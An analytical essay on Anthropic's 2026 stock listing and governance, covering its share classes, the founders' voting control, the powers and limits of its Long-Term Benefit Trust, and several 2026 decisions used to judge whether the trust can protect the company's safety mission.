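Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The opening price briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

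Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, with 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company that seven co-founders own | No | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
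| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

The general vote covers most questions that go to stockholders, including the election of the other three directors. The founders would win that vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A holder opposed them. They can't use that majority to fill the trust's four seats, so their 50.1% should be counted separately from the trust's votes.

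Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If most of them can't agree, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Ordinary shareholders therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

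The founders can also keep this power while giving away most of their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each has pledged to donate 80% of their stock. Together they own about a tenth of the company, so after the donations they would own about 2% and still hold 50.1% of the general vote. They would have less financial reason to take risks, but still some, since each would keep about $4 billion in shares at the offer price.

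Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but both hold Class N shares and can't vote for any director. Anthropic therefore has less reason to listen to them than an ordinary company would have to listen to two investors with 28% of its stock. They can still pressure Anthropic as suppliers. Zinner describes contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on suppliers' financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but finds no evidence that a supplier has used these contracts to pressure the company.

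The listing strengthened Anthropic's position with investors for a while. The company expects to raise about $117 billion after fees from the public offering and a private sale to suppliers and other technology companies. But it has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, almost all on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months after September 2026. At that rate, the new money would last about 20 months. Anthropic must pay most of those bills whether or not it releases its next model, so a long delay would use up cash that could otherwise help it refuse investors' demands.

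### Who can end the trust

Before the listing, a large majority of investors could end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in covering Fried and Reiter's paper. Loops found no such power in the company's charter. The charter allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed, so the power had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public. Until November 2025, amending the trust reportedly required 75% of most of the voting stock, or majorities of the founders and preferred stockholders.

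The most discussed clause, which lets ordinary shareholders end the trust, now applies only after the founders' Class F share lapses. 凤凰网's summary reports that ending the trust would then take the votes of 85% of these shareholders, and that the trust could also step aside with the board's approval. The Class F share lapses once the founders' voting company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The founders can also give it up ten years after the listing, in November 2036 at the earliest.

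Until then, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The clearest example is the employees' possible vote on the designated director. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also planned to give employees a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues.

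| Period | Who can overrule or end the trust | Who can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the listing | A large majority of investors | A large enough minority of investors |
| While the founders hold Class F | The founders and employees together | Either the founders or the employees |
| After Class F lapses | 85% of ordinary shareholders | Holders of just over 15% of those votes |

The 85% threshold is hard to reach, but how hard depends on whether non-voting shares count. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting Class N shares. If only the other two-thirds count, holders of about 57% of the whole company could end the trust, and holders of a little over 10% could block them. Both figures would rise if Amazon or Google sold its stake to an unaffiliated buyer, because the shares would then become Class A.

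Turnout could matter even more. Suppose the holders of a fifth of the voting shares don't vote. If the rule requires 85% of all voting shares, the other shareholders couldn't end the trust even if they all voted to. If it requires 85% of the votes cast, the holders of 68% of the voting shares could end it.

Public shareholders won't have this vote before 2036 unless at least five of the seven founders leave. Forecasters increasingly expect the most dangerous decisions about AI to be made within a few years, so Anthropic's founders and employees will have the most influence over the trust when those decisions are made.

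### Failsafe or kill switch

Anthropic calls the power to change the trust without the trustees' consent a "failsafe", because the trust was an experiment and investors would need a way out if it went badly wrong. The company's 2023 description also says that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. In this view, the power to overrule the trustees helps the trust last by keeping them moderate, as Fried and Reiter expect, and by reassuring investors. The listing partly supports this view, since investors bought $81.3 billion of stock knowing that a trust would choose most of the board.

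Critics call the same clause a "kill switch". If holding back a model cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 10%, shareholders would lose $150 billion, and the trustees might approve the model to avoid a shareholder vote to overrule them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay published before the listing, argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

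The high threshold makes overruling the trust less likely once public shareholders have the vote. A few index fund managers together hold around a fifth of the shares in many large American companies. If they came to hold as much of Anthropic's voting stock, they could protect the trust by themselves, and their broad holdings would give them some reason to.

The clause is more worrying while the founders hold Class F. Investors can't use it against the founders' wishes, so it gives the trustees little reason to please investors but good reason to please the founders and staff. That does no harm as long as both groups want to be careful. But if the founders became reckless, the trustees would need the employees' support, and many employees would have a lot of money in the company's shares.

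The trust's choice of directors fits both interpretations. It has appointed Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the Trump White House. Investors can be comfortable with these directors. The trustees may have sensibly avoided an early conflict with investors, or they may already be choosing directors who won't challenge investors.

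### Secrecy and expertise

Outsiders can't settle the argument without the trust's full terms. Four days before the October filing, the Wall Street Journal's article in Bilanz described them as undisclosed. The filing made several of them public, including the rules for the designated director. Earlier that month, loops had asked Anthropic to publish the whole trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the trust is apparently a party. The voting agreement might limit whom the trust can appoint. For example, a promise to elect only directors acceptable to the chief executive would greatly weaken the trust's right to fill four seats.

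A company might have good reasons to keep some terms private, such as how it shares security information with trustees, but there seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing who can dismiss or overrule them. The trust doesn't have to make public filings, so people outside Anthropic depend on what the company chooses to disclose or has to disclose.

Critics also question the trustees' knowledge of AI. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of the four made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, did, but he left the trust in 2024 and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's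 board.

Mowshowitz concludes that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The board has a similar gap. Its safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan at least comes from an industry where companies must show regulators that a product is safe before selling it, which is useful experience for reviewing an AI developer's tests.

Technical expertise didn't save OpenAI's board in 2023, and trustees can ask specialists for help. Bernanke has also made very unpopular decisions with incomplete information, which may be closer to a trustee's hardest task than reading a technical report. But trustees who can't judge the evidence themselves depend on someone else to tell them when it is alarming. If that person works for the company, the trustees have the same problem as OpenAI's safety committee.

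### Three decisions in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The board approves changes to this policy, and the company consults the trustees on them. The trust's appointees weren't yet a majority of the board, so they couldn't have stopped the change by themselves. Consultation leaves little record, so it's unclear whether the trustees argued against the change or recommended it.

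The trustees' directors had a majority for several weeks in April and May, but they didn't restore the promise. This suggests that they or the trustees accepted the change, or at least didn't think it was worth contesting. They may have feared helping less careful rivals, which would be a respectable reason. Still, the trust didn't preserve the most expensive safety promise Anthropic had made.

The release of Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence for the trust. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and in April Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations instead of selling it to everyone. The trustees reportedly encouraged this. If so, they were following a particular model at the right time, and the company gave up some revenue.

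But it isn't clear that the trustees changed anything. Managers who already wanted a restricted release would have welcomed the trustees' encouragement. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be careful, because a wave of attacks using its model would have angered customers and governments. The episode would be much stronger evidence that the trust protects the mission if managers had planned a general release and the trustees had talked them out of it.

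The dispute with the Pentagon cost Anthropic more. The company gave up a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing to lift its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Department of War then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

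The $200 million was small for Anthropic, but a fight with the government could have cost far more, and the company didn't back down. Its decision was expensive and it lasted, so it meets two of the conditions for keeping a mission. But some scholars credit the decision to the company's leadership under chief executive Dario Amodei, not to its corporate form.

Comparisons with other developers support those scholars. Both OpenAI, which has mission guardians, and Google, which doesn't, reached agreements with the Pentagon. Anthropic's structure may still have helped Amodei refuse. Preferred stockholders elected only one of the seven directors, so investors who wanted the contract couldn't easily replace Amodei. A company's structure can protect a chief executive who wants to keep to the mission, even if it couldn't force a reluctant one to.

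### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite the promise the company dropped in February.

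Anthropic had given its side of this argument in its filing three weeks earlier. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. It is willing to have outside evaluators work inside the company, but thinks slowing down will achieve little unless the whole industry slows down too. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much the company would give up for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to do that, but a trustee might wonder whether the investors who bought the shares now expect it never to slow down.

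The signers and Anthropic largely agree that self-improving AI is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a company that believes this should try to build it first. Anthropic's stated purpose of developing AI responsibly can support either answer, so the trustees could approve of the attempt without betraying their mission. If the trustees published their own reasons, outsiders could at least tell whether they had weighed the objection or left the question to the founders.

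### What would count as a real test

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who gets to say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. We can't tell from the decisions made in 2026 whether the trust does, because no public account of them shows the trustees opposing the founders. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that investors check whether the authority to pause a release remains in place after the company misses a revenue target. That is a good start, but a pause ordered by Amodei would again be evidence mainly of his own character.

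A real test would require the founders to oppose the trust. Suppose they want to release a model, and the trust's directors vote to hold it back for three months. Anthropic had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so losing 15% of a quarter's sales to the delay would cost it about $2.5 billion, and the company might miss analysts' forecasts. If the model stayed unreleased until new evidence justified releasing it, and the directors and trustees kept their positions for the following year, that would show the trust can protect the mission. The trust would have failed if the founders and employees overruled it, or if the directors changed their minds as the share price fell.

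The empty board seat could provide an earlier and easier test. The trustees could fill it with someone who has worked on AI safety and has criticized the company, much as OpenAI's foundation did with Christiano. If it is the designated seat, the nominating committee would have to accept that person or ask the employees to decide.

American securities rules require a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days, so the trust can no longer dismiss a director without investors finding out. Investors would get no such report if the trustees persuaded a director to approve a release.
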